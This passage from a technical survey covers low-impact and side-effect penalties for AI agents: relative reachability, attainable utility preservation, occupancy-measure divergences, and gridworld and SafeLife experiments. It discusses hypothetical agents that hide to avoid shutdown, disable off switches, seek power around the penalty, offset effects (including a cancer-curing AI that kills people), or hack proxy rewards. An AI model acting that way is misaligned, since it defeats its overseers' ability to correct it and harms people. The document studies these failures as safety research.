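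Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator instead. It keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks for help. If the true hypothesis is in the set, the imitator never overestimates how likely the person is to take an action, so the divergence from the imitator is at least as large as the divergence from the person, and limiting the first also limits the second. The agent asks for help less and less over time, but nobody had a practical way to compute such an imitator when the paper appeared. An ensemble of ordinary models might approximate it, though Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend one where a catastrophe is possible, because it could leave out the hypothesis that matters.

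## Penalties computed state by state: reachability and attainable utility

After choosing a baseline, the designer still has to choose how to measure a state's distance from it. The older impact penalties do this at every step with a deviation measure d(s; s′), where s is the current state and s′ is the baseline state. The measures below depend on what the agent can still do afterwards, so they distinguish a chair the robot has moved, which it can put back, from a vase it has smashed, which it cannot repair. A measure that only counted differences between s and s′ would treat both cases alike.

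### Reachability

The reachability of state y from state x is

$$R(x;y)=\max_\pi\,\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

where N is the number of steps that policy π takes to get from x to y, and γ_r is a discount factor of at most 1. When γ_r is 1, R is simply the highest probability of ever getting there. The obvious penalty is 1 − R(s; s′), the unreachability of the baseline state. But it hits its maximum at the first irreversible step, so breaking a hundred vases incurs the same penalty as breaking one. If the task itself needs an irreversible step, as an omelette does, the agent has no reason left to be careful about anything else.

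Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues introduced to fix this, averages over all states instead of looking only at the baseline state:

$$d_{RR}(s;s')=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S}\max\big(R(s';x)-R(s;x),\,0\big)$$

Each state x contributes the amount by which it has become harder to reach than it would have been from the baseline.

In the robot example as it stands, the measure doesn't distinguish Goal from Broken, where the robot is stuck beside a broken vase. The robot can reach all four states from Home, but it can't leave Goal or Broken. In either case it loses access to three of the four states, so both score 3/4.

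Suppose instead that the robot can walk back through the Corridor to Home. The state must then record the robot's place (three possibilities) and whether the vase is whole, which makes six states. With γ_r = 1 and a baseline of waiting at Home, the penalty at Goal is 0 because the robot can still reach all six states. The penalty at Broken is 3/6 because the robot can no longer reach the three states with a whole vase. If the penalty applies at every step the robot spends in a state, *careful* incurs none and *fast* incurs 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. *Careful* is therefore the better policy for any λ above 0.2, whereas total variation put both policies at the same distance from *wait*.

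With γ_r = 0.9, the measure also penalizes reversible changes. Broken then scores 0.452. Goal scores 0.109, because Home and everything beyond it take two steps longer to reach from there. *Careful* is now the best of the three policies only for λ between about 0.29 and 8.7. Above that range, the robot stays at Home.

Relative reachability is sensitive to magnitude, but less so as damage accumulates. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a room with two vases, which has four states. Breaking one vase leaves two of the four reachable, for a score of 1/2. Breaking both leaves one, for a score of 3/4. In a room with more vases, breaking k of them gives a score of 1 − 2^(−k), so the first adds 0.5 and the tenth adds about 0.001. They suggest weighting some states more than others, perhaps with weights learned from human feedback, which could also correct this.

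The measure also detects swaps. If the second vase is broken in the baseline and the agent has broken the first one instead, the score is 1/4, even though the agent has the same number of options as in the baseline. A penalty on the loss of empowerment, which measures how much control an agent has over future states, could miss such a swap.

### Attainable utility

States are a crude list of things worth preserving, and there are too many pairs of them to compute in any large environment. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace them with a set of auxiliary reward functions R₁ to R_N. For each one, Q_i(s, a) is the discounted total of that reward the agent could collect if it took action a in state s and then pursued R_i as well as possible. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) compares each action with the no-op action ∅:

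$$R_{AUP}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i\left|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

The denominator keeps the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards.

In the six-state house, one auxiliary reward gives 1 for each step with the vase whole, and another gives 1 for each step with it broken. If the robot does nothing at Home, it can still attain 10 on the first (1 per step forever, at γ = 0.9) and 8.1 on the second, since it could break the vase one step later. If it takes the shortcut, it can attain 1 and 9. The changes are 9 and 0.9, so the penalty is 9.9/18.1, or about 0.55. Stepping into the Corridor leaves the first value unchanged and lowers the second by 0.81, for a penalty of about 0.04. The shortcut's penalty applies to the action, not the resulting state, so *fast* incurs it only once but keeps collecting reward. As a result, *careful*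 beats *fast* only when λ exceeds about 1.9.

The argument for AUP is based on treating reward design as a repeated game in which the designers supply a reward, the agent optimises it, and the designers correct it after seeing what went wrong. An early mistake does little harm as long as the agent can still do well on the corrected reward. Nobody knows that reward in advance, but an action that ruins the agent's prospects on many arbitrary rewards has probably ruined them on the correct one too. This requires attainable values to be correlated across reward functions, which has to be tested empirically. In one gridworld, Turner and colleagues found that five randomly generated auxiliary rewards were enough to prevent the side effect.

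A later result supports the idea that AUP penalizes reversible actions only lightly. If the agent can move between two states in either direction within k steps, then for any reward function with values between 0 and 1, the attainable values of the two states differ by at most (1 − γ^k)/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and k = 2, this bound is 1.9, compared with a largest possible difference of 10.

### Future tasks

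In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues derive a similar measure from an assumption about why side effects matter, namely that people will want the agent to do something else in the same environment later. Each possible future task i is to reach some goal state, and F(i) is its probability, uniform over states in their experiments. The agent earns an extra reward

$$r_{aux}(s)=\beta\,D(s)\sum_i F(i)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\right]$$

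where N_i(s) is the number of steps the best policy takes from s to the goal of task i, and β is the importance of future tasks. D(s) is 1 if the current task has just ended and 1 − γ otherwise, which treats 1 − γ as the chance that the task ends at any given step.

This version rewards interference. The earlier sandwich story can be reduced to two states, *sandwich* and *eaten*. If the robot does nothing, the person eats the sandwich after the first step. With γ = 0.9 and both future tasks equally likely, the robot earns 0.45β from the second step onward if it lets the person eat, and 0.855β if it holds on to the sandwich, because both goals then stay achievable.

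The remedy is to run a second, imaginary agent from the baseline state. The real agent gets credit for a future task only when both agents have reached the goal, so the exponent becomes the larger of the two step counts. Inaction has already made *sandwich* unreachable for the imaginary agent, so the real agent gains nothing by keeping it reachable. Holding on to the sandwich now earns 0.405β, less than the 0.45β for letting the person eat. In a deterministic environment, this filtered reward creates exactly the same incentives as relative reachability. The derivation therefore gives relative reachability a justification it had lacked, but only for deterministic environments.

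### Losses or all changes

Krakovna and colleagues write relative reachability and attainable utility in one form, which they call a value-difference measure:

$$d_{VD}(s;s')=\sum_x w_x\,f\big(V_x(s')-V_x(s)\big)$$

Here x runs over sources of value, V_x(s) is how much of x the agent can attain from s, and w_x is a weight. Relative reachability uses states as its sources and sets f(d) = max(d, 0), which counts only losses. Attainable utility uses reward functions and sets f(d) = |d|, which counts gains as well. The choice of sources is independent of the choice of f, so one can also count all changes in reachability or only losses in attainable utility.

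Turner and colleagues defend penalizing gains as well as losses, even though people don't mind an agent becoming better able to do what they want. Their example is an agent that predicts its own shutdown. Once the agent is off it can attain nothing, so every value under inaction is zero. Hiding in the factory to avoid being switched off therefore raises every value. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage hiding, while a penalty on all changes would penalize it about as heavily as anything the agent could do.

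But counting all changes makes offsetting worse. In the conveyor-belt test with the inaction baseline, every penalty that counted all changes led the agent to put the vase back, including the undiscounted reachability penalty, which had caused no offsetting when it counted only losses. Krakovna and colleagues add that a penalty on all changes can also discourage the agent from making improvements people want. Neither version of f does well on everything, and which one is safer depends on the baseline.

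### The gridworld tests

The first experiments used gridworlds, small boards on which an agent moves one square at a time. Krakovna and colleagues tested every combination of baseline and measure with a tabular learner, which keeps a separate value for each state and action. They trained it for 10,000 episodes and averaged the results over 20 random seeds. Besides the sushi and vase tests, they used a board on which a box blocks the way to the goal. The short route pushes the box into a corner for good. A slightly longer route pushes it to the side. The agent can push it back from there, but then ends up on the wrong side of the box and can't restore the exact starting state, so both routes are irreversible. On this board, scored on the same 0-to-1 scale as the sushi test, unreachability scored 0 with all three baselines, while relative reachability and attainable utility scored close to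 1 with each.

Relative reachability and attainable utility, both with a stepwise inaction baseline, did best over the three tests, along with undiscounted relative reachability with the ordinary inaction baseline. For each penalty and board, the experimenters chose the weight that scored best on a measure of true performance hidden from the agent. This makes every method look better than it should, because a designer who had such a measure could have trained the agent on it.

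Turner and colleagues ran their own set of five boards, partly borrowed from earlier suites. They used 30 random auxiliary rewards and varied one design choice at a time. An agent scored 1 point for reaching the goal and −2 for causing the side effect. All the agents except the unpenalized learner and the model-free AUP agent planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the board.

| Agent | Box in corner | Person in the way | Off switch | Vase put back | Pallet stopped |
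|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fails | fails | fails | passes | passes |
| AUP, stepwise inaction | passes | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| AUP without a model | passes | passes | fails | passes | passes |
| AUP, starting state | passes | passes | fails | passes | fails |
| AUP, inaction from the start | passes | passes | passes | fails | passes |
| AUP, losses only | passes | passes | fails | passes | passes |
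| Relative reachability | passes | passes | fails | fails | passes |

In the last column, a pallet is moving towards a person and the agent should leave it alone. The off-switch column distinguishes the designs. The episode ends unless the agent disables the switch within its first two steps, and the agent should let it end. An agent without a model compares disabling the switch with waiting for one step. After waiting, it could still disable the switch on the next step, so waiting hardly changes what it can attain. The penalty for disabling the switch is therefore 1, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would give 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at the discount used. Planning ahead with inaction rollouts restores the full penalty.

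The relative reachability agent in this comparison used the inaction baseline and counted only losses. Its two failures match those of the AUP variants with the same features, and Turner and colleagues expect it would pass every test if it used their baseline and counted all changes. The table therefore gives more evidence about baselines and f than about whether to preserve states or rewards. The two groups also disagree on one cell. Krakovna and colleagues found that agents with the starting-state baseline left the off switch alone under every penalty, including attainable utility. Their implementations differ, and results on boards this small are evidently sensitive to such details.

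The future-task experiments also included a harder environment, a variant of the puzzle game Sokoban in which the agent collects coins and can jam boxes against walls on the way. Collecting a coin is irreversible, so the agent could not return to the start after collecting one. A reward only for being able to return therefore gave it no reason to avoid jamming boxes, and it jammed both boxes on the smaller board and all three on the larger. An agent with the exact future-task reward jammed none on the smaller board, but the exact method ran out of memory on the larger one. When a neural network estimated the reward, the agent jammed an average of 0.53 boxes on the smaller board and 1.04 on the larger.

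### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced a benchmark for side effects, stated that relative reachability and AUP needed more research before they could be applied to environments with large, changing state spaces. SafeLife builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. The agent earns reward for building or removing certain patterns, while the green patterns around it don't affect its reward. Even walking past a pattern can set off a chain of changes.

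*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP there with a single auxiliary reward that was not designed by hand. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps. A neural network then learned to compress each observation into one number, which served as the auxiliary reward. The agent spent the next million steps learning the Q-values of this reward, then 3.9 million learning the task with the AUP penalty, while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. The side-effect score compared the positions of the green cells at the end of an episode with where they would have been if the agent had never touched them.

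The table below compares AUP with an agent trained with the same algorithm but no penalty. The last column covers a simpler alternative, which penalized every cell that differed from the starting state.

| Task | AUP's side effects, relative to no penalty | AUP's reward, relative to no penalty | Simple state-change penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easy | 28% | higher | few side effects, less reward than AUP |
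| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | lower | fewer side effects and less reward than AUP |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about equal | far fewer side effects, less reward |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% | usually no reward at all |

The last row is the best evidence for AUP. In a world that changes by itself, the simple penalty on changed cells left the agent wandering, while AUP cut the damage by more than half and raised the reward. In the other three tasks, only the agent changes anything, so penalizing every changed cell is close to penalizing the damage itself. The simple penalty prevented more damage than AUP in two of those tasks.

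Other results are harder to explain. Four or eight auxiliary rewards did worse than one, the opposite of what happened in the gridworlds. Turner and colleagues were surprised and offered no firm explanation. A random function of the screen, with no learned compression, did little on three of the tasks but cut side effects by 48% on the last. In a separate sweep of settings on the easy task, the default version caused just over half of the unpenalized agent's side effects, rather than 28%. Turner and colleagues also tested most agents on the same boards used to train them, and side effects tended to rise as the number of boards grew. The method clearly had an effect in a large environment, but the theory that many auxiliary rewards stand in for the true one does not explain the result very well.

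### The world with the agent and without it

All of these measures score one state against another. An earlier proposal, *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, compared whole distributions and is in that respect an ancestor of penalties on occupancy measures. Write X for the event that the switch-on signal reaches the AI, and ¬X, the baseline, for the event that it doesn't. No two possible worlds agree atom for atom, so Armstrong and Levinstein describe each world w by a long list of coarse variables, V_w. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and they think the list would need millions or billions of entries. The penalty is the largest change in the probability of any one combination of values:

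$$R=\max_w\big|P(V_w\mid X)-P(V_w\mid \neg X)\big|$$

The AI uses its own estimates of the variables, so nobody has to measure them. They also don't have to be things people care about. The idea is that an AI cannot take over the world without disturbing at least some of them.

With the robot's four states as the cells and the existing controller as the baseline, this penalty is 0.45 for *careful* and 0.891 for *fast*, close to the total variation distances. With billions of variables, the maximum behaves quite differently from total variation. Suppose that the future without the AI is spread evenly over a thousand cells and the future with it over a thousand other cells. The two futures don't overlap, so total variation, which adds up the changes, is 1, but the maximum is only 0.001 because no single cell changes by more than that. The maximum does detect an AI that forces the world into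 one particular outcome, which is the danger Armstrong and Levinstein had most in mind, and they mention that softer versions of the maximum might work too.

They also sketch alternatives but test none of them in experiments. One measures how much knowing that the AI is on changes the expected value of any utility function in a large set, which anticipates AUP's auxiliary rewards. Another measures how much data about the future an observer would need before the odds that the AI had been on reached ten to one. A third compares the two distributions with a general-purpose divergence.

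### What became of the line

By 2026 the question had largely moved from small simulated robots to language-model agents, which act by calling software tools. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) traces the question to relative reachability and notes that, for these agents, researchers have mostly asked it when evaluating a finished model or left it to guards that check each action as it happens. *POLAR* (2026), one such guard, searches for a sequence of tool calls that would undo what the agent is about to do. It gives full credit for an exact inverse, less for a call that only compensates, and none where the effect is irreversible. This is close to the original idea of reachability, except that people specify in advance which calls reverse which.

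AUP has a more direct descendant. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep its formula but replace the Q-values with scores from a panel of overseers, which can be smaller language models:

$$\Delta(s,a)=\sum_i\big|q_i(s,a)-q_i(s,a_0)\big|$$

where q_i is the score from overseer i and a₀ is a cautious default action. The agent picks the action with the highest utility minus λΔ, and λ rises after each harmful outcome and falls after harmless ones. They tested this on a text adventure from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that labels unethical choices. One Claude model chose the actions and five calls to a smaller one served as overseers. Without a penalty, the violation rate was 21.5% and the average reward 54. With a target rate of 10%, the agent committed violations at a rate of 10.9% and earned 49, while always taking the most ethical option earned 35.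 The method also held violations near the target in a coding test with an agent that had instructions to misbehave.

This version needs no Q-values or training, which removes AUP's main practical obstacle. However, someone must observe the harm after each step to adjust λ, and the method assumes that the default action is harmless. The older penalties were meant to work without measuring harm, but other recent work also measures it directly. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts a multiple of the rate at which an action harms people relative to a reference action, which requires a measured outcome such as a patient's health.

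### Objections and replies

*The agent can gain power around the penalty.* Armstrong and Levinstein concede that a sufficiently powerful AI could take control of the world and then set all the coarse variables to any values it liked. Their list of variables is meant to catch the AI while it is still gaining that power. Each added variable makes an undetected route harder to find because the AI has to satisfy all of them at once. AUP addresses the problem more directly by penalising gains in attainable reward, since an agent that gains power can attain more of almost any reward. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which reprints both AUP papers, presents AUP as a defence against power-seeking.

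AUP's weakness is that it measures only what the agent itself can attain. The agent could build a second machine that gathers resources for the task without taking orders from anyone. If the agent also restricted its own future actions, as in Armstrong's example of the agent that makes itself unable to go south, its attainable values could stay the same as under inaction. Turner and colleagues list distant effects that don't show up in the agent's auxiliary values as a limitation of their SafeLife work. Armstrong and Levinstein describe a related problem, in which many low-impact AIs together have a large impact. They suggest making each AI indifferent to the others, but call this a patch rather than a principled solution.

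*The penalty blocks useful work.* In SafeLife, raising the final λ to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving. In the gridworlds, where reaching the goal ends the episode and any chance of auxiliary reward, the agent never finished a task when λ was above 1. *RLVP* (2026) reports a similar collapse into inaction when a penalty targets unproductive steps, and recommends penalizing only specific bad actions that a machine can check. Even a penalty on actual harm can reduce useful work. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), language-model agents did each other favours that sometimes hurt an absent team. Penalizing this harm cut the share of harmful favours in cases set up as traps from 43.9% to 24.1%, but it also cut the share of favours granted overall from 77.5% to 70.5%.

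Turner and colleagues reply that a designer can start with a high λ and lower it until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein doubt that this always works, because news that the AI had done anything at all might change the world. They would rather write exceptions for the effects people want. In one of their schemes, two AIs have to aim a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth. One supplies the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical. Each assumes that the other is switched off and that the laser will therefore miss, so neither expects to have much impact. With both coordinates, the laser hits the asteroid. The scheme fails if either AI can observe that the other is running.

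One objection is that a penalty can't distinguish good changes from bad ones without reference to values. Relative reachability gives every state equal weight, and AUP's auxiliary rewards may be random, so breaking a vase and demolishing a slum can receive similar penalties. Defenders of AUP reply that the penalty only has to keep enough options open for people to correct the agent later. That works for a vase, but it doesn't help when the right action is itself irreversible and urgent.

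Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, built a test of this kind from a Chinese story about a boy who smashes a water vat to save a child inside. Their agent earns reward for reaching a goal and receives an AUP-style penalty, which is based on random rewards and counts only losses. In the simplest version, the vat stands in the agent's path. Without the penalty, the agent smashed the vat and freed the trapped person in 98.7% of episodes, but only because that was the quickest way to the goal. The agent never did this when the vat stood off to one side. With the penalty, the rescue rate in the simplest version fell to 0.3%, because the penalty counts a smashed vat as a loss whether or not anyone is inside.

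Tong and colleagues raised the rate to 99.8% by adding a second term that rewards the agent for improving what the trapped person can attain. The agent estimates this from its own experience of being stuck in vats. It still left empty vats intact. Nobody has to specify what the person wants, but the term adds a judgement that the penalty alone lacked, that the person's options matter enough to justify breaking a vat.

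## Choosing what to compare: single actions, states or features

A designer can compare the agent's choice of action in each state with the reference policy's choice there, or compare whole occupancy measures, instead of scoring one state against another as relative reachability and attainable utility do. The result also depends on how much of the world the state includes.

### Adding up states or comparing distributions

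A state-by-state penalty with a fixed baseline state is linear in μ, like an ordinary reward. Suppose the penalty is 1 per step in Broken and 0 elsewhere. *Fast* then incurs 0.9, and the robot's existing controller incurs 0.009. A policy that flips a coin before each run to choose between *careful* and *fast* incurs 0.45, halfway between their penalties.

A divergence from the controller's occupancy measure gives the controller no penalty, although it spends 0.9% of its time in Broken. Under the KL divergence, which averages the logarithm of μ(s)/μ0(s) over the agent's time, the penalty is 0.47 for *careful* and 3.97 for *fast*. The coin flip's penalty is 1.60, well below the midpoint of those two, 2.22, because it spends fifty times as long in Broken as the controller does, while *fast* spends a hundred times as long.

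A divergence penalty therefore suits events that are normal in small numbers, such as a car waiting on an on-ramp. If an event should never happen and the designer can specify it, a direct penalty on that event is simpler and stricter.

### Actions or the states they lead to

Developers who fine-tune language models usually penalize choices of action. At each state the agent visits, they compare its action probabilities with those of the reference policy π0:

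$$D_{\text{act}}(\pi,\pi_0)=\sum_s\mu(s)\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\ln\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_0(a\mid s)}$$

In the example, the policies differ only at Home, where the controller steps into the Corridor with probability 0.0891 and takes the shortcut with probability 0.00182. *Careful* always steps into the Corridor, so its divergence at Home is ln(1/0.0891) = 2.42. It spends 0.1 of its time there, so the penalty is 0.24. For *fast*, the divergence at Home is ln(1/0.00182) = 6.31 and the penalty is 0.63.

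The action penalty for *fast* is thus 2.6 times that for *careful*, compared with 8.4 times when the penalty compares states. An action penalty counts the decision to take the shortcut once, however long the vase stays broken. If γ rises to 0.99 and the controller keeps the same probabilities at each step, the action penalty for *fast* drops to 0.063, while the state penalty barely changes, at 3.94. The drop does no harm in this house, because the shortcut's advantage in return shrinks almost as much. It becomes a problem when a small change in behaviour brings a lasting gain in reward.

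Laidlaw and colleagues illustrate this with a simulator in which an agent sets insulin doses for patients with type 1 diabetes. The true reward measures the risk to the patient's health, but the proxy reward prioritizes the cost of insulin. An agent trained on the proxy becomes somewhat more likely to give slightly less insulin than the base policy. Its choices at any moment are almost the same as the base policy's, but the shortfalls accumulate until the patient's glucose is far outside the healthy range. An action penalty therefore compares two similar distributions of doses, while an occupancy penalty compares two very different distributions of glucose levels. In their experiments on this simulator, occupancy penalties improved on the base policy's true reward, but no action penalty did.

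They also prove that almost no action penalty can guarantee an improvement in true reward. Their proof uses an environment with four states, two of which serve only to make the proxy correlate with the true reward. The other two are Good, where the true reward is 1 and the proxy reward is −1, and Bad, where these values are reversed. The agent can move from Good to Bad but not back. The base policy makes this move with probability 1 − γ per step, and a second policy makes it twice as often.

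With γ = 0.99 and a correlation of 0.5, the second policy leaves Good with a probability of 2% per step instead of 1%, and its action penalty under KL is only about 0.0003. Yet its proxy return is 0.083 higher than the base policy's, and its true return is 0.083 lower. As γ approaches 1, the penalty shrinks towards zero but the gain in proxy return does not. The proof covers every penalty that increases with an f-divergence between action probabilities, such as KL. For any penalty weight, there is an environment of this kind where the penalised objective goes up while the true reward goes down.

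An occupancy penalty avoids this because it depends on the share of time spent in Bad, which rises from 12.5% to 16.7%. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence and weighted according to the correlation. Here it comes to 0.144, which is more than the policy gains. They prove that if a policy's proxy return minus this penalty exceeds the base policy's proxy return, its true return is also higher than the base policy's, provided that it does only things the base policy sometimes does.

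In the impossibility result, the penalty is fixed before the environment is chosen. A designer who knows the environment can still limit where the agent goes by limiting its actions. Xu, Li and Yu (2019), in *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning*, prove that the total variation distance between two policies' state occupancies is at most γ/(1 − γ) times the average distance between their action probabilities. For *fast*, the average action distance is about 0.0998, so with γ = 0.9 the bound is 0.898, and the actual state distance is 0.891. For *careful*, the bound is 0.82 but the actual state distance is 0.459, because the bound allows for the worst case in where each action leads. With γ = 0.99, guaranteeing a state distance below 0.1 in this way would require an average action distance of about 0.001, which would also rule out many harmless changes. *SAT* (2026), a method for training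 teams of language models, relies on a bound of this type and caps the divergence at each state in every update.

Comparing states also worked better in imitation learning experiments. In *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019) compared behavioural cloning, which copies an expert's action in each recorded state, with two methods that match the expert's state-action occupancy. With four demonstrations of a simulated running robot, behavioural cloning scored −62 and the other two methods scored about 8,000. One of those two used KL divergence in the same direction as behavioural cloning, so the direction of the divergence doesn't explain the gap.

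This probably overstates the weakness of action penalties. Behavioural cloning learns nothing about states missing from the demonstrations, whereas an action penalty compares the two policies in whatever states the agent reaches. A variant of behavioural cloning that asked the expert for actions in the states the learner visited did about as well as the occupancy methods when each had 32 demonstrations.

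A penalty that compares states still penalizes good changes as well as bad ones. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) scored three kinds of trained policy in gridworlds: a safe one, one that exploited the proxy, and one trained on the true reward. Often, no weight on an occupancy penalty gave the policy trained on the true reward the highest score. If a real improvement takes the agent at least as far from the safe policy as a hack does, and the hack earns more proxy reward, the hack scores higher at any weight.

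### One response or many turns

When a language model answers a single prompt, penalizing divergence between occupancy measures is the same as penalizing divergence between response distributions, for any divergence computed from probability ratios. The prompt is the state and the whole response is one action. The policy doesn't affect how often each prompt appears, so the prompt's probability cancels in the ratio μ(s, a)/μ0(s, a), leaving π(a | s)/π0(a | s).

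Developers can also treat each token (a word or part of a word) as an action and the text so far as the state. Laidlaw and colleagues show that the KL penalties still agree, up to a constant factor. Only one sequence of tokens leads to each text, so the log-ratio for a text is the sum of the log-ratios for its tokens. Token i, counting from zero, contributes at its own step and at every later step, and the weights of these steps add up to γ^i. The total is

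$$D_{KL}(\mu,\mu_0)=\sum_{i=0}^{\infty}\gamma^i\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[D_{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_i),\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid s_i)\big)\big]$$

which is the action penalty divided by 1 − γ. This agreement requires adding up the whole text. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026), which studies a common algorithm for training language models, gives an example with two tokens. An older version of the model wrote the first token far more often than the current version does, but both are equally likely to write the second token after it. Checked by itself, the second token shows no change, although the mismatch in the text before it can be arbitrarily large.

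Agents that edit files or talk to customers over many turns do not meet the conditions of this proof, because users and tools respond unpredictably and many different sequences of commands can delete the same file. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two penalties to differ for such agents.

If the state is the full transcript, the state and transcript penalties are the same even when other people's replies are random, because the probabilities of those replies are the same under both policies and cancel, like the probability of the prompt. The penalties differ when the state describes the contents of the disk instead of the route the agent took. If an agent words its commands unusually but leaves the disk as the base policy would, it then receives no state penalty, whereas a transcript penalty penalizes every change of wording.

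### What belongs in the state

The robot's house shows how much the description matters. The table gives the KL charge for each policy, with the controller as the baseline.

| What the penalty compares | Careful | Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Action choices | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| Full histories | 2.42 | 6.31 |
| State-action pairs | 0.71 | 4.61 |
| States | 0.47 | 3.97 |
| Whether the vase is whole | 0.01 | 3.92 |
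| States, with the vase out of sight | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Whether the robot is at Home | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Adding detail never lowers a KL divergence between occupancy measures, so comparing full histories gives the largest penalties. But it separates *fast* from *careful* no better than comparing action choices does, because the penalties for both are ten times larger. The most useful description records only the vase, and lets the robot go to the other room with almost no penalty. The designer has to know that the vase matters to choose this description, though, and low-impact methods were supposed to work without that kind of knowledge.

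The penalty on state-action pairs is the sum of the penalties on states and on action choices, so comparing pairs penalizes unusual actions even when they lead to ordinary states. Laidlaw and colleagues show that their guarantee also holds for states alone if neither the proxy reward nor the true reward depends on the action. In their experiments, comparing pairs worked better on the traffic and glucose tasks, and comparing states worked better in a simulated pandemic.

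*Learning from Observation* (2025), a survey of imitation learning, points out that comparing only states can miss differences in behaviour. In the earlier two-room example, a policy that stays put and one that keeps changing rooms have the same state occupancy. Comparing pairs of consecutive states distinguishes the two policies and does not require a record of the reference policy's actions.

The penalty can fail if it compares descriptions of the world that are too fine. At the level of atoms, every action changes almost everything. Arbital's *Low impact*, an article on an AI alignment website, explains that the penalty may then reach its maximum whatever the agent does, and so no longer affect its choices. This problem might appear only late in development. An agent with a crude model of the world may believe that most of its actions affect little, and behave cautiously in training. With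 a better model, it finds that every action affects everything, and the penalty stops working just as the agent becomes more capable.

More detailed descriptions also need more data. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) says that estimating the occupancy measure is the main bottleneck when states and actions are continuous.

A description that is too coarse can miss side effects. For example, a penalty that records only whether the robot is at Home cannot protect the vase. Coarse totals also let an AI offset one change with another. Arbital describes an AI that cures cancer and then kills enough people to keep the global death rate where it was. Recording causes of death would make this harder, but the AI would then also incur a penalty for the fall in cancer deaths. The designer could exempt everything that follows from completing the task, but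 that may exempt too much. If the task is to paint cars pink, the exemption should cover people noticing the colour but not self-replicating paint.

Naiff and Goel give a counterexample to using large physical objects as a middle level of comparison. In their example, an AI calculates that its actions have pushed the Earth slightly off balance, which will noticeably shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. Measured by displaced mass, killing every human would be trivial in comparison. They conclude that the designer has to specify what matters to people. Armstrong and Levinstein intended their very long list of coarse variables to avoid having to do so. Arbital suggests a less demanding use for an imperfect measure, sorting a plan's effects by size and showing the largest to human operators.

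Features can also help with states that the reference policy never visits, where the true reward could be arbitrarily bad. In one version of their method, Liu and colleagues assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. The designer can then apply what they learn about the weights in familiar states to unfamiliar ones, as long as the list of features is complete.

An occupancy measure includes delayed damage without inaction rollouts, but discounting reduces its weight. Suppose the robot leaves a door open and the wind breaks the vase fifty steps into the run. With γ = 0.9, everything from then on has a total weight of about 0.005, which is less than the controller's occupancy of Broken (0.009), so the accident does not look unusual. With γ = 0.99, the weight would be 0.61. If the state also records whether the door is open, the penalty can start well before the vase breaks.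 One advantage of discounting is that it makes orbital shifts in a billion years irrelevant.

*Partial observation.* If the robot's camera can't see the vase, Goal and Broken look identical, and the penalty for *fast* drops from 3.97 to 0.55. Laidlaw and colleagues include a gridworld in which the agent can hide the true state from itself. A robot that waters tomatoes can step into a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear watered and the proxy reward is high, although the true reward doesn't improve. A penalty based only on how the tomatoes look couldn't distinguish this from being in a well-watered garden. A penalty that includes the robot's position could still work, because the sprinkler is at the end of a narrow hallway that a policy trained to water tomatoes has little reason to enter.

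Designers often handle partial observation by adding past observations to the state, as the glucose simulator does with earlier glucose readings and insulin doses. This can reveal slow changes that don't show up in a single reading. But if the state keeps every observation and action, the KL penalty on occupancy equals the action penalty times a constant.

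## Choosing the divergence

Once the baseline and the contents of the state are fixed, the divergence D determines how the penalty grows as the agent's occupancy measure μ moves away from μ0. Even if *fast* is farther from the controller than *careful* under two divergences, the robot can break the vase ten times as often with one as with the other. Most of the candidates are Bregman divergences, and the properties of that family largely determine how they behave.

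### Bregman divergences

Take a smooth convex function Φ of the occupancy measure, the generating function, and draw its tangent at μ0. The Bregman divergence is the height of Φ above that tangent at μ:

$$D_\Phi(\mu,\mu_0)=\Phi(\mu)-\Phi(\mu_0)-\nabla\Phi(\mu_0)\cdot(\mu-\mu_0)$$

Here ∇Φ is the gradient of Φ, a list with one partial derivative for each entry of μ. A convex function never lies below its tangents, so D is never negative, and it is zero at μ0. With μ0 fixed, every term after Φ(μ) is constant or linear in μ. D is therefore convex in its first argument, which makes the penalised objective a convex reinforcement learning problem. Swapping the arguments usually changes the value of D, and D need not be convex in its second argument.

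The slope of D at μ is ∇Φ(μ) − ∇Φ(μ0), so the adjusted reward is r − λ(∇Φ(μ) − ∇Φ(μ0)). Milosevic and Scherf point out that many standard algorithms already improve a policy in small local steps. These algorithms can use such a slope as their reward and recompute it as the policy changes.

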